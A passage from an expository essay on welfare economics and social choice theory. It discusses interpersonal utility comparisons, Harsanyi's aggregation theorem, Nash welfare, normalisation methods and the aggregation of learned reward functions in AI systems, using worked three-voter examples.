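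To see how the proof works, suppose three people have utilities of 0, 3 and 6 under option x, and 2, 2 and 5 under option y. Both options have a total utility of 9.

1. Subtract from each person the smaller of their two utilities, which are 0, 2 and 5. This leaves (0, 1, 1) for x and (2, 0, 0) for y. Unit comparability permits a different subtraction for each person, so the social ranking of x and y stays the same.
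2. Put each list in increasing order, which gives (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2). Anonymity, combined with independence and strong Pareto, makes a reordered list exactly as good as the original.
3. Subtract the smaller number in each position again. This leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
4. Put these in increasing order. Both are now (0, 0, 1), so x and y are equally good.

The same steps work for any two lists with equal sums. If x instead gave the third person 7, strong Pareto would make it better than the original x, and therefore better than y. By the same reasoning, any option with a larger sum is better than one with a smaller sum.

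Each condition rules out some alternative rule. Roberts notes that without anonymity, the rule could be a weighted sum that counts some people more than others. Without strong Pareto, it could rank all options as equally good. If independence were dropped, the Borda count would satisfy the remaining conditions.

Changing the information class leads to a different moral theory. D'Aspremont and Gevers replace unit comparability with ordinal level comparability and add two mild conditions: people who are indifferent among all the options do not affect the outcome, and the rule does not always favour the best-off. The only remaining rule is leximin, which compares the worst-off people under each option and, if they tie, moves on to the second worst-off. Utilitarianism also satisfies both added conditions, so the two theories share every condition except the one about information.

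Unit comparability also requires more than knowing who gains more than whom. Suppose a move from y to x benefits one person and harms two others, and the gain is larger than either loss. If the gain is 5 and the losses are 4 and 3, the total falls by 2. If the gain is 10 instead, the total rises by 3, though the order of the three amounts is unchanged. Roberts considers rules that compare two options using only the order of people's gains and losses between them. The only such rule that is non-dictatorial, meets weak Pareto and always produces a social ranking gives two people equal weight and ignores everyone else. A planner with enough other options can use them to measure each gain and loss, and then add up the amounts.

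### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

Nash welfare is the product of people's utility gains over a baseline, such as the outcome if they fail to agree. It takes its name from John Nash, who proposed this product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. If d is the baseline option, the Nash welfare of x is

N(x) = (u₁(x) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(d)) × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(d)),

and the rule applies when everyone gains. Now replace each uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ. The constant bᵢ cancels in the subtraction, and person i's gain becomes aᵢ times as large. Every option's product is therefore multiplied by the same number, a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ, and the options keep their order. In a sum, aᵢ multiplies only person i's part, so it changes how much that person counts relative to the others.

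Suppose that in the low-C profile a failed election would leave every voter with a utility of −1. Compared with that baseline, each A-first voter gains 2 if A wins, and the third voter gains 1. The table shows what happens if we multiply all the third voter's utilities, including the baseline, by 10.

| Option | Sum of gains | Sum after rescaling | Product of gains | Product after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
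| A | **5** | 14 | **4** | **40** |
| B | 4 | **22** | 2 | 20 |
| C | 3.3 | 13.2 | 1.331 | 13.31 |

The outcome with the largest sum changes from A to B, but A has the largest product both times. The product still depends on strength of preference. In the high-C profile, C's product is 1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9 = 6.859, which exceeds A's 4. With this baseline, Nash welfare selects the utilitarian optimum in the low-C and high-C profiles but not in the high-stakes profile. If the third voter really has ten times as much at stake, a rule unaffected by the rescaling does not account for that difference.

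The rule needs the baseline. If we multiply the raw utilities in the low-C profile, A and B each score 0 because somebody values each of them at 0, and C wins with 0.001. If we subtract the baseline first, A wins. The comparison between A and C depends on another option, the baseline, so the rule violates independence, which is how it avoids Sen's impossibility result.

### Combining learned reward functions

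The lack of a common unit of utility is a practical problem for AI developers who want a system to serve several people. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies people who share an environment but have different reward functions, which assign a number to each action in each situation. A program can infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, but not its scale, because doubling all the rewards or adding a constant does not change which behaviour is best for that person. Adding the inferred functions would therefore give some people more influence for no reason.

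Alamdari and colleagues use voting rules instead. Their options are policies, which specify how the system acts in each situation, possibly at random. The usual Borda count scores an option by how many others rank below it, which does not work here because there are infinitely many policies. They therefore represent each policy as a point in a space, according to how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. A policy's score from one person is the share of the space's volume made up of policies that the person likes no better than that one. The Borda winner is the policy with the highest total score. Another rule, max-quantile, selects the policy whose lowest score from any person is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always scores at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, with everyone.

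These rules use more information than a ranked ballot, because random policies are in effect lotteries. Suppose the three voters face one situation with three possible actions, A, B and C. The policy space is then a triangle with one action at each corner. For a voter who values C at c on a scale from 0 to 1, the policies no better than C fill a fraction c of the triangle. C therefore scores 0.1 from each voter in the low-C profile and 0.9 in the high-C profile. The rule recovers strength of preference, but it gives the same scores in the low-C and high-stakes profiles.

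Alamdari and colleagues simulated inspections of five warehouses, where the system could check at most one at a time. Each simulated person cared about certain warehouses, and a random factor set the size of that person's penalties for incidents. With five people, one person's factor could be up to 20 times another's. The table gives the Gini index of people's returns, after rescaling each person's possible returns to run from 0 to 1. A Gini index of zero means perfect equality.

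| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Maximin, with ties broken by the next worst-off | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The utilitarian rule achieved the highest total by almost ignoring one person. This is a serious fault if the random factors are meaningless, as they would be for reward functions inferred from behaviour. If the factors reflected how much each person stood to lose, a utilitarian would want the system to favour those with larger losses. Measuring equality on rescaled returns assumes that the factors do not reflect this.

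### A change of unit or a change in well-being?

Sen's invariance conditions treat two profiles as equivalent if a permitted change turns one into the other. Everyone's utility numbers might double because people are twice as well off, or because the planner has halved the unit of measurement. Sen pointed out in 1977 that the conditions cannot distinguish these cases.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate the problem with two people. Option x gives them well-being levels of 40 and 70, and option y gives them 50 and 50. A planner might choose the option with the larger sum, but favour the worst-off if anyone falls below a poverty threshold. With a threshold of 30, the planner chooses x. If everyone's well-being halves, x gives 20 and 35, y gives 25 and 25, and the planner switches to y. If the planner then also halves the unit of measurement,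 the numbers return to their original values, although people are still worse off. A standard social welfare functional has only the numbers as input, so it must rank x above y again. Morreau and Weymark propose making the scale part of the input, so that the planner can adjust the threshold when the unit changes and still respond when people become worse off.

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) replaces utility numbers with the levels of well-being they represent. A planner who works with the levels themselves needs no arbitrary unit, so every change in the input is a real change in somebody's well-being. Nebel argues that the invariance conditions then need a separate defence, because a lack of comparability does not imply them.

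One of Nebel's examples is a rule that sets a benchmark gain for each person, expresses that person's other gains as multiples of it, and adds up the multiples. If someone's real gains grow tenfold while the benchmark stays the same, those gains count ten times as much in the total. The rule violates cardinal non-comparability, even though it doesn't compare one person's well-being with another's. Nebel defends a similar rule by analogy with physical measurement, where we can ask whether one object is hotter than boiling water and whether another is heavier than a kilogram without comparing temperature with mass.

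This weakens the usual reading of the theorems. Arrow's and Sen's results no longer show that a planner without interpersonal comparisons must accept a dictator. D'Aspremont and Gevers's result also becomes less persuasive as an argument for utilitarianism. If levels of well-being are not comparable between people, the ordinary anonymity condition rules nothing out in Nebel's framework, because two people's levels cannot be swapped. Nebel has to replace it with a condthat allows people to swap gains. Together with strong Pareto, this condition is enough to derive utilitarianism, but Nebel thinks the condition nearly assumes the conclusion.

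If we can detect well-being only by comparing one level with another, we may never know whether everyone's well-being has doubled. A theory that depends on such differences then assumes facts that we cannot observe. Nebel accepts this as a reason to prefer theories that satisfy the invariance conditions, other things being equal, but does not think it decisive, because the correct ranking of options may be partly unknowable.

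The objection does not defeat the argument about rankings, because that argument does not require the correct social ranking to be invariant. The low-C, high-C and high-stakes populations differ in how much people really gain or lose, yet they cast the same ballots. Nebel's rules would not help the algorithm, because applying them requires information about how each voter's gains compare with that voter's benchmark, which the ballots do not contain.

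## Can one person's utility be compared with another's?

Voters would cast the same ballots and give the same answers about lotteries in the low-C profile and the high-stakes profile, where the third voter's utilities are ten times as large. If comparisons of utility between people have no meaning, the two profiles describe the same situation in different numbers. There is then no total utility for A or B to maximize, so it is not a mistake for a voting rule to select A. If comparisons do have meaning, the third voter may have more at stake, and the ballots omit a fact that determines which option is best.

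### The case against comparison

William Stanley Jevons, who helped make utility a mathematical subject in the 1870s, doubted that anyone could compare two people's feelings. In *The Theory of Political Economy*, he argued that a person's choices show which of two pleasures is greater for that person. But one person could feel every pleasure and pain a thousand times more intensely than another and still make the same choices, so nobody could discover the difference. Jevons concluded that "no common denominator of feeling seems to be possible", and added that economics did not need one, because each person weighs a motive only against their own other motives.

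The economist Lionel Robbins turned this doubt into an objection to a popular argument for redistribution. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The more people have of anything, the less they value an additional unit of it.
2. Therefore, the more income a person has, the less they value an additional pound.
3. Therefore, a rich person values an additional pound less than a poor person does.
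4. Therefore, moving money from rich to poor increases total utility, as long as production does not suffer.

Robbins accepted that an additional pound may matter less to a person as they get richer. But the third step compares two people, and nothing in the first two steps supports such a comparison.

Robbins used two disagreements to show that comparing different people's satisfaction is a different kind of question from comparing one person's preferences. If two economists disagree about which of two goods someone prefers, they can ask the person or watch what the person buys. If they disagree about whether one person gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than another gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because each person might claim to be the more satisfied. Robbins added that examining their blood wouldn't measure their satisfaction either.

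Robbins also considered the reply that people compare satisfactions every day. In Western democracies, people usually assume that everyone in similar circumstances has the same capacity for satisfaction, but other societies have assumed otherwise. Robbins thought that if a member of a high caste claimed to get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a member of a lower caste, we could call the claim hateful but not refute it. He was happy to treat people as equals in this respect but objected to presenting that decision as a scientific finding.

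Arrow went further, writing in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this claim to the influence of Robbins and other economists of the period. Arrow's impossibility theorem does not support the claim, because the theorem assumes that utilities cannot be compared between people.

### Unobservable, meaningless or a value judgement

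These sceptics make three different claims, with different consequences for the utilitarian optimum.

| Claim about comparisons | Consequence for the utilitarian optimum |
|---|---|
| No evidence can settle them | It may exist, but we cannot be sure which option it is |
| They have no meaning | It does not exist, except where every possible choice of units gives the same answer |
| They are value judgements | It depends on the values of whoever makes the comparison |

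Jevons argued mainly for the first claim and Arrow for the second. Robbins combined the first with the third, calling comparisons "essentially normative". In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, Robbins described the practical implications of their differences as "very slender". An article on Mises Wire points out that this reply does not reject comparisons as meaningless, although economists often cite Robbins for that view. Even in 1932, Robbins allowed economists to assume a value judgement and work out what follows from it.

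Showing that no evidence can settle a comparison of utility does not by itself show that the comparison is meaningless. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) calls a claim underdetermined if the evidence is consistent with both the claim and an incompatible rival, and indeterminate if there is also no fact about which is correct. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that all possible observations underdetermine even our theories of physics, but he did not conclude that physics has no facts. The sceptics therefore have to show why underdetermination would rule out facts about comparisons of utility if it doesn't do so in physics.

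List argues that comparisons of utility would be possible even if they were indeterminate. Quine thought that translation between languages was indeterminate, because incompatible translation manuals could fit everything that speakers say and do. People translate successfully anyway, because they follow long-standing conventions about which manual to use. List suggests two ways to settle comparisons of utility. We could assume a fixed connection between utility and something observable, for example that the same signs of distress indicate the same loss of utility in everyone. Or we could give certain states of affairs a special moral significance, for example by deciding that everyone whose basic needs are just met counts as equally well off.

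A convention of this kind gives the utilitarian a total to maximise. But if no fact makes one convention correct, a society with a different convention could find a different optimum for the same people without making a mistake. Whether a voting rule misses the optimum would then depend on the convention, so indeterminacy is still a serious problem for anyone who thinks total utility is something to discover.

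### Satisfied preferences and people's well-being

The answer also depends on what we compare. Rossi's *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons* treats this choice as prior to whether comparison has empirical meaning and whether it is possible. Many economists say that a person's utility simply represents their preferences. On this view, people are well off to the extent that the world is as they want it to be, whether or not they feel satisfied.

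The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this view cannot support the comparisons needed for morality. Suppose we want to know whether C satisfies one voter's preferences better than another's. With only their rankings, we can try to compare how high C stands in each. In the three-voter election, every voter has one option above C and one below it. When we added option D just below C on every ballot, C had two options below it, though nobody's attitude to C had changed. How high an option stands therefore depends on which options we count. If we count lotteries as options, infinitely many lie above and below C. Hausman concluded that rankings allow us to compare people only by whether they have their first choice, their last choice, or something in between.

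If a voter's utilities have an upper and a lower limit, lotteries can show where C lies between that voter's best and worst options. Hausman argued that the only correct way to compare satisfaction is then the zero–one rule, which gives everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1. But people at the top of their own scales do not seem equally well off if some have modest wishes and others have extravagant ones. Hausman took this as a reason to reject the idea that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. It may still be possible to compare well-being itself, such as how healthy or happy people are.

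In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub replied that Hausman's arguments for the zero–one rule fail. Weintraub also objected to the premise that any acceptable theory of well-being must allow ethically acceptable comparisons, because that premise could also be used against other plausible theories of well-being. Even if Weintraub is right, the options people have imagined still seem a poor basis for deciding how much each person has at stake.

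### Imagining oneself in another's place

The economist John Harsanyi, a leading defender of comparing people's utilities, thought that sceptics had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) begins with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. If everyone had the same tastes, the ticket holder would only need to imagine how much they would enjoy the concert in each friend's position. Because tastes differ, they must also imagine having each friend's tastes.

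Harsanyi expressed this with an extended utility function, V. Let S be a person's situation, including their resources, and let R be the psychological characteristics that explain why their tastes differ from other people's. These characteristics result from the person's genes, education and experience. The person's utility is then

u = V(S, R),

and V is the same function for everyone, because it represents general laws of psychology. We know these laws only roughly, so we make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. But a judgement that may be mistaken still has a meaning. Harsanyi accepted that some cases could be beyond us. Someone who sees no appeal in an obscure form of abstract art may have no way to tell whether its admirers enjoy it greatly or deceive themselves.

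Comparisons of how well off people are can also provide the missing unit. In the low-C profile, lotteries reveal each voter's utilities on a separate scale. Suppose we judge that the third voter would be exactly as well off with B as an A-first voter would be with A, and as well off with A as the A-first voter would be with B. The distance between the best and worst outcomes is then the same for both voters, so the multiplier k for the third voter's utilities is 1. Two matching points fix the relation between two people's scales, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

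Hausman objected that we have no evidence for a function like V. Psychologists can study how a person's upbringing affects what they prefer. But to compare people, we also need to know how well off each person is when those preferences are satisfied, and we can't learn that by studying their preferences.

Harsanyi's approach nevertheless makes the more extreme sceptical examples harder to defend. If V is the same for everyone, any two people with the same characteristics in the same situation are equally well off. Someone who claims ten times the normal capacity for satisfaction must then identify a characteristic that explains it, and caste alone is a poor candidate. The sceptic can still deny that the same causes produce the same feelings in different people, but we assume they do whenever we infer that another person is in pain. This assumption doesn't tell us how to compare people whose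 characteristics differ.

Pivato adds that people already compare different minds within a single life. Adults judge that they enjoy playing the piano more than they did as teenagers, and patients considering therapy try to judge whether a changed outlook would make them happier. Pivato argues that if people can compare their own past and possible future selves, they can plausibly compare at least some other people too. The analogy is imperfect because people have no memory of being someone else, as they do of being younger.

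The economist Peter Hammond interpreted comparisons of utility between people as expressions of ethical preferences. On this reading, saying that an extra pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one partly means that the poor person should have it. Robbins could have agreed that such a statement is normative, but Hammond regarded it as a legitimate basis for social decisions. This interpretation does not require us to observe anyone's mental state, but we cannot then use the comparison as independent evidence that the poor person should have the pound.

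### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi also tried to derive utilitarianism from assumptions about decisions under risk. The aggregation theorem, from *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), concerns lotteries over social outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three conditions:

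- Each person's ranking of the lotteries, from better to worse for that person, satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The overall ranking of the lotteries, from better to worse for society, also satisfies those axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The theorem says that the overall ranking then follows a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities,

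W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

with positive weights. The reasoning has three main steps:

1. If two lotteries give everyone the same expected utilities, each is at least as good as the other for everyone, so they are equally good overall. The overall value of a lottery therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities.
2. Suppose a coin toss decides between two lotteries. Each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give them. Because the overall ranking also satisfies the axioms, the overall value is the average of the two lotteries' overall values.
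3. The same holds for a coin with any bias. The only functions that preserve averages in this way are weighted sums, possibly with a constant added. The condition that a lottery is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody lets us choose positive weights.

The theorem shows that a social ranking must be additive if the three conditions hold, but it does not determine the weights. In the low-C profile, equal weights make A the best option, but a weight of 10 for the third voter gives the same totals as in the high-stakes profile and makes B the best. Both overall rankings satisfy all three conditions. We could instead multiply the third voter's utilities by 10 and take an ordinary sum, but we would still have to choose the 10. We therefore need some other way to compare one person's utility with another's.

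The essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* likens unequal weights to an election where some people's votes count more than others'. Harsanyi proposed a second argument to rule out unequal weights. It supposes an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society and wants to do as well as possible. The observer's expected utility is the average of everyone's utilities, so each person has the same weight. But equal chances give everyone equal weight only after the observer has put their utilities on a common scale, which requires comparing being an A-first voter who gets A with being the third voter who gets B.

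Critics also dispute the conditions. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the overall ranking need not satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Suppose two people need the same indivisible medicine, and giving it to either would be equally good. The axioms imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to one of them outright. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

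Sen and the economist John Weymark raised another objection. Even if the theorem is correct, it concerns sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and those may differ from well-being. Suppose two people are cautious, and would each accept a certain well-being of 25 in place of an even chance of 0 or 100. The square root of well-being represents such preferences, because 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. Now compare an unequal outcome with an equal one:

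| Outcome | Well-being of the two people | Total well-being | Their utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 and 100 | **100** | 0 and 10 | 10 |
| Equal | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | **12** |

Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal outcome, but a utilitarian who wants the most well-being would choose the unequal one. Sen and Weymark therefore argue that the theorem supports utilitarianism only if we have a separate reason to identify von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with well-being.

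Greaves replies that the objection assumes well-being already had an exact numerical scale. Before the 1940s, utilitarians talked about amounts of happiness or welfare without specifying which of several possible scales they meant. If the scale was left open, Harsanyi was entitled to define it using choices under risk, and then to ask whether utilitarianism was true on that scale. This reply is persuasive if there is no better way to say that one gain in a person's life is twice as large as another, but less persuasive to anyone who thinks we can judge the sizes of gains directly. Greaves applies the argument only to the scale within one person's life, so it does not provide weights for comparing different people's gains.

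### Rough comparisons and partial rankings

Sen thought that the debate had left too little room between exact comparisons and none at all. In the example of Nero and the burning of Rome, suppose that each of a million other Romans lost as much as Nero gained, with everyone measured on their own scale. Nero's gain would exceed the total loss only if his utility counted more than a million times as much as the average Roman's. Even the thousandfold difference that Jevons imagined would be far too small.

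The low-C profile shows how rough comparisons can rank options. Its totals are 2 for A, k for B and 0.2 + 0.1k for C. Suppose we are confident only that the third voter's multiplier k lies between 1/2 and 3. The difference between two totals changes at a constant rate as k rises, so we can tell whether one option wins throughout the range, as Sen's method requires, by checking the two ends.

| Options | Difference between totals | If k = 1/2 | If k = 3 | Ranking |
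|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 − k | 1.5 | −1 | Undecided |
| A and C | 1.8 − 0.1k | 1.75 | 1.5 | A above C |
| B and C | 0.9k − 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | B above C |

We know that C is not the optimum but cannot choose between A and B. This differs from a tie, because any small addition to A's total would break a tie in A's favor. Here, adding 0.1 to A's total leaves the result undecided, because B would still be ahead at k = 3. The partial ranking is still consistent. If one option beats a second for every permitted k, and the second beats a third for every permitted k, then the first also beats the third for every permitted k.

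Narrowing the range of k makes the ranking more complete. If k lies between 1/2 and 3/2, A ranks above B and B above C. With no limits on k, none of the three pairs is ranked, which leaves only the Pareto order. In the high-C profile, the original range is enough to identify C as the optimum, although it does not rank A against B.

The two A-first voters may also have different units, so we give each of the three voters their own weight. In the low-C profile, A's total is the sum of the A-first voters' weights, and B's total is the third voter's weight. As long as no voter's weight is more than twice another's, A's total is at least as large as B's. We can therefore tolerate considerable uncertainty about everyone's units if we already know how strong each voter's preferences are.

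Sceptics can ask where the limits come from. Someone who insists that their own satisfactions count ten times as much will not accept a maximum of 3, and they can reject it without contradicting any experiment. Sen's method gives definite answers only after we have ruled out such claims. But Pivato points out that many public decisions need only crude comparisons, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Close decisions between people in similar circumstances may remain undecided.

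### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a common unit for utility, the smallest improvement a person can notice. Yew-Kwang Ng gave the proposal a mathematical foundation in 1975, and still defends it in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. By this measure, if one person gains ten units and another loses five, the gain is twice as large as the loss.

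Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, try to obtain this unit from choices alone. They start from an example by the psychologist Duncan Luce. A coffee drinker cannot tell a cup without sugar from a cup with one grain of sugar, or a cup with one grain from a cup with two. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would be indifferent to any amount of sugar, but most people notice a spoonful. Suppose instead that person i prefers x to y only if

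uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) > δᵢ,

where δᵢ is the smallest difference in utility that the person can notice. Psychologists typically set this threshold at the difference that people detect 75 per cent of the time. By observing choices along a series of closely spaced options, we can count the noticeable steps between any two of them. Multiplying the person's utilities by 10 also multiplies the threshold by 10, so the number of steps stays the same.

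To get from these counts to a social ranking, Argenziano and Gilboa assume that society also has a threshold, and they add a condition called Consistency. If a change affects only one person's goods and leaves everyone else's exactly as they were, society prefers the change exactly when that person does. A change that one person can only just notice is therefore one that society can only just notice, whoever the person is. Everyone's smallest noticeable improvement then counts equally, and the result is a sum in which each person's utility is divided by their threshold:

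W(x) = u₁(x)/δ₁ + u₂(x)/δ₂ + … + uₙ(x)/δₙ.

Suppose that in the low-C profile, each A-first voter's last and first choices are 10 noticeable steps apart, and the third voter's are 50 apart. A then totals 20, B 50 and C 7, so B is the optimum. A ballot with three options cannot reveal these numbers. Counting steps does not contradict the invariance argument, because it requires many intermediate options and preferences that do not form an ordinary transitive ranking.

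The proposal agrees with some common moral judgements. An extra 100 metres' walk from a parking space may be hardly noticeable to a healthy person but very noticeable to a disabled one, so the disabled person has the stronger claim to the nearer space. In other cases, it seems to favour people who notice finer differences. Someone who can distinguish dozens of similar wines would have more at stake in the choice of wine than someone who can distinguish only a few, even if both enjoy their favourite equally. Argenziano and Gilboa concede that counting noticeable differences can be counterintuitive and suggest that some cases require a model that also includes time and uncertainty.

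The method makes the unit observable in principle, which answers the complaint that no test is possible. But Robbins could still ask why one person's noticeable step should matter as much as another's. The Consistency condition assumes that it should, which is again an ethical judgement.

### Is an election supposed to measure welfare?

Some defenders of voting accept that rankings cannot identify the outcome with the greatest total utility but deny that this is a fault. In their view, an election gives people equal power over a shared decision and does not measure how much good each outcome would do. If the third voter got more votes for feeling more strongly, the other two would have less say in a matter that concerns them all.

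A theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May lends some support to this view. With two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every possible set of votes, treats all voters and both options equally, and responds positively when voters change their minds. None of these conditions involves welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that rankings are easier to defend as the input to a voting method than to a planner's judgement of what is best for society.

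Utilitarians can reply that the consequences of an election still matter when voters have equal power. Suppose 51 voters would each gain 1 unit of utility from a proposal and 49 would each lose 10. The proposal passes under majority rule, and total utility falls by 439. A defender of equal power might add constitutional rights to protect the minority, but would then have to decide which losses are serious enough to deserve protection, which is hard to do without comparing what is at stake for different people.

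Giving voters equal power also doesn't settle which rule to use when there are more than two options. Plurality, the Borda count and pairwise majority all treat voters equally, yet they can elect three different winners. Welfare is one possible basis for choosing between them. A utilitarian may even support one vote per person on practical grounds, because people would exaggerate if strong feelings earned them more votes, but would abandon equal votes if a better method became available.

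Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that theorists may legitimately compare people's utilities when they evaluate voting rules, and that these comparisons make strategic voting look beneficial. A strategic voter may abandon their favourite to help a second choice that has a better chance of winning. A voter whose favourite is worth 1 to them has much more reason to do this if their second choice is worth 0.9 than if it is worth 0.1. Strategic ballots can therefore convey some information about strength of preference that honest rankings omit.

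## Putting utilities on a common scale by normalisation

Lotteries reveal each person's utilities on a separate scale, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can discover how the scales relate. Normalisation applies the same formula to everyone's utilities instead of trying to discover this. Hausman's zero–one rule is the best-known example, but there are several others. In the table, min, max and mean are the lowest, highest and average utilities that a person assigns to the options, and s is the standard deviation, the square root of the average of (u(y) − mean)² over all options y.

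| Normalisation | New utility of option x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit range (the zero–one rule) | (u(x) − min) / (max − min) | The last choice has 0 and the favourite has 1 |
| Unit sum | (u(x) − min) / (sum of u(y) − min over all options y) | The last choice has 0 and the utilities add up to 1 |
| Variance | (u(x) − mean) / s | The utilities have mean 0 and variance 1 |

If we replace u with au + b, the constant b cancels and a multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction equally, so the results don't depend on the choice of zero or unit. If someone is indifferent among all the options, the formula divides by zero. We can give that person 0 for every option, because they have no effect on which option wins.

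Computer scientists often use a looser version of unit sum, in which utilities are non-negative and add up to 1 but the last choice may be worth more than 0.

### Two options and three options

With two options, rankings are enough to identify the option with the greatest total utility under unit-range normalisation. Each voter's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0. If p voters prefer x and q prefer y, the totals are p and q, so the majority winner has the greatest total. Unit sum gives the same values, and variance normalisation gives every voter a gap of 2 between the options. All three methods agree because each voter has only one utility difference, and normalisation makes it the same size for everyone.

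The looser version of unit sum does not have this property. In the tied election where a's supporters valued both options at about 1/2, one more vote for a would give it a majority, but b would still have about three times a's total utility.

A third option brings back the problem. In the three-voter election, let c₁ and c₂ be the values of C for the two A-first voters, and c₃ its value for the B-first voter. With unit range, the totals are

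- A: 2
- B: 1
- C: c₁ + c₂ + c₃

Normalising each voter's utilities to unit range rules out B as the optimum. It divides the third voter's utilities in the high-stakes profile by 10, which makes that profile identical to the low-C profile. A and C both remain possible, because the low-C and high-C profiles already have unit range and the ballots cannot distinguish them. C beats A exactly when the average of the three middle values is above 2/3, so choosing between them requires information about those values that the ballots don't contain. With m options, each voter has m − 2 unknown values between 0 and 1.

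### When normalisations disagree

Even a planner who knows everyone's cardinal utilities may get different answers from different normalisations. Suppose the two A-first voters value A at 1, C at 0.6 and B at 0, and the third voter values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.

For unit sum, we divide each A-first voter's utilities by 1.6 and the third voter's by 1.9. For variance normalisation, we divide by their standard deviations, which are about 0.411 and 0.450 respectively. In the table, we keep every voter's last choice at 0 in all three cases, because subtracting the mean would lower every option's total by the same amount and so wouldn't change the order of the options.

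| Normalisation | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner | Weight of the third voter relative to an A-first voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit range | 2 | 1 | **2.1** | C | 1 |
| Unit sum | **1.25** | 0.53 | 1.22 | A | 0.84 |
| Variance | 4.87 | 2.22 | **4.92** | C | 0.91 |

The last column shows why the normalisations disagree. If k is the third voter's weight, A's total is 2 and C's is 1.2 + 0.9k, so C beats A when k is greater than 8/9 (about 0.89). Unit sum puts k below this threshold because the third voter likes two of the three options, so that voter's utilities are divided by a larger sum. Each normalisation assigns a value to the unknown multiplier k, and in this example a difference of a few hundredths in that value changes the winner.

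Some people thought it was fair to give everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1, but Sen replied in 1970 that making each person's utilities sum to 1 was just as symmetrical. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord quote this reply in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, but deny that the choice of normalisation has to be arbitrary.

### The case for unit range

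Adding up unit-range utilities is called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) show that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms for preferences over lotteries. The main change is that independence of irrelevant alternatives no longer requires the social ranking to ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Dhillon and Mertens explain that the original axiom must be weakened because, without other options for comparison, people's preferences between two options cannot show who feels more strongly about them.

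Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule with simpler axioms. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum, using unit-range utilities. Its weights may still depend on everybody's preferences, so the planner could give extra weight to someone with unusual wishes. Three axioms rule this out and make the weights equal:

1. Separability requires the trade-off between two people to depend only on those two people's preferences. Each person's weight then depends only on their own preferences.
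2. Invariance concerns options that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the other options. If people change their minds about which lottery, the trade-offs must stay the same. With enough variety in the preferences that people may have, this makes each person's weight constant, so the planner cannot discount someone for having bad taste.
3. Anonymity requires the planner to treat people alike, which makes the weights equal.

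The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo present their axioms as a possible description of how a planner chooses and do not argue that a planner ought to choose this way.

A more direct argument appeals to impartiality. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) consider two people who disagree about which of two lotteries is better, while everyone else is indifferent. They measure the strength of each person's preference using a gamble between that person's best and worst outcomes. The strength is the increase in the chance of the best outcome that the person would value as much as getting the preferred lottery instead of the other. If the two preferences are equally strong by this measure, the planner must treat the lotteries as equally good. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, one person's gain of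 d then offsets the other's loss of d, so w₁d = w₂d and the two weights are equal. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure rests on a normative judgement.

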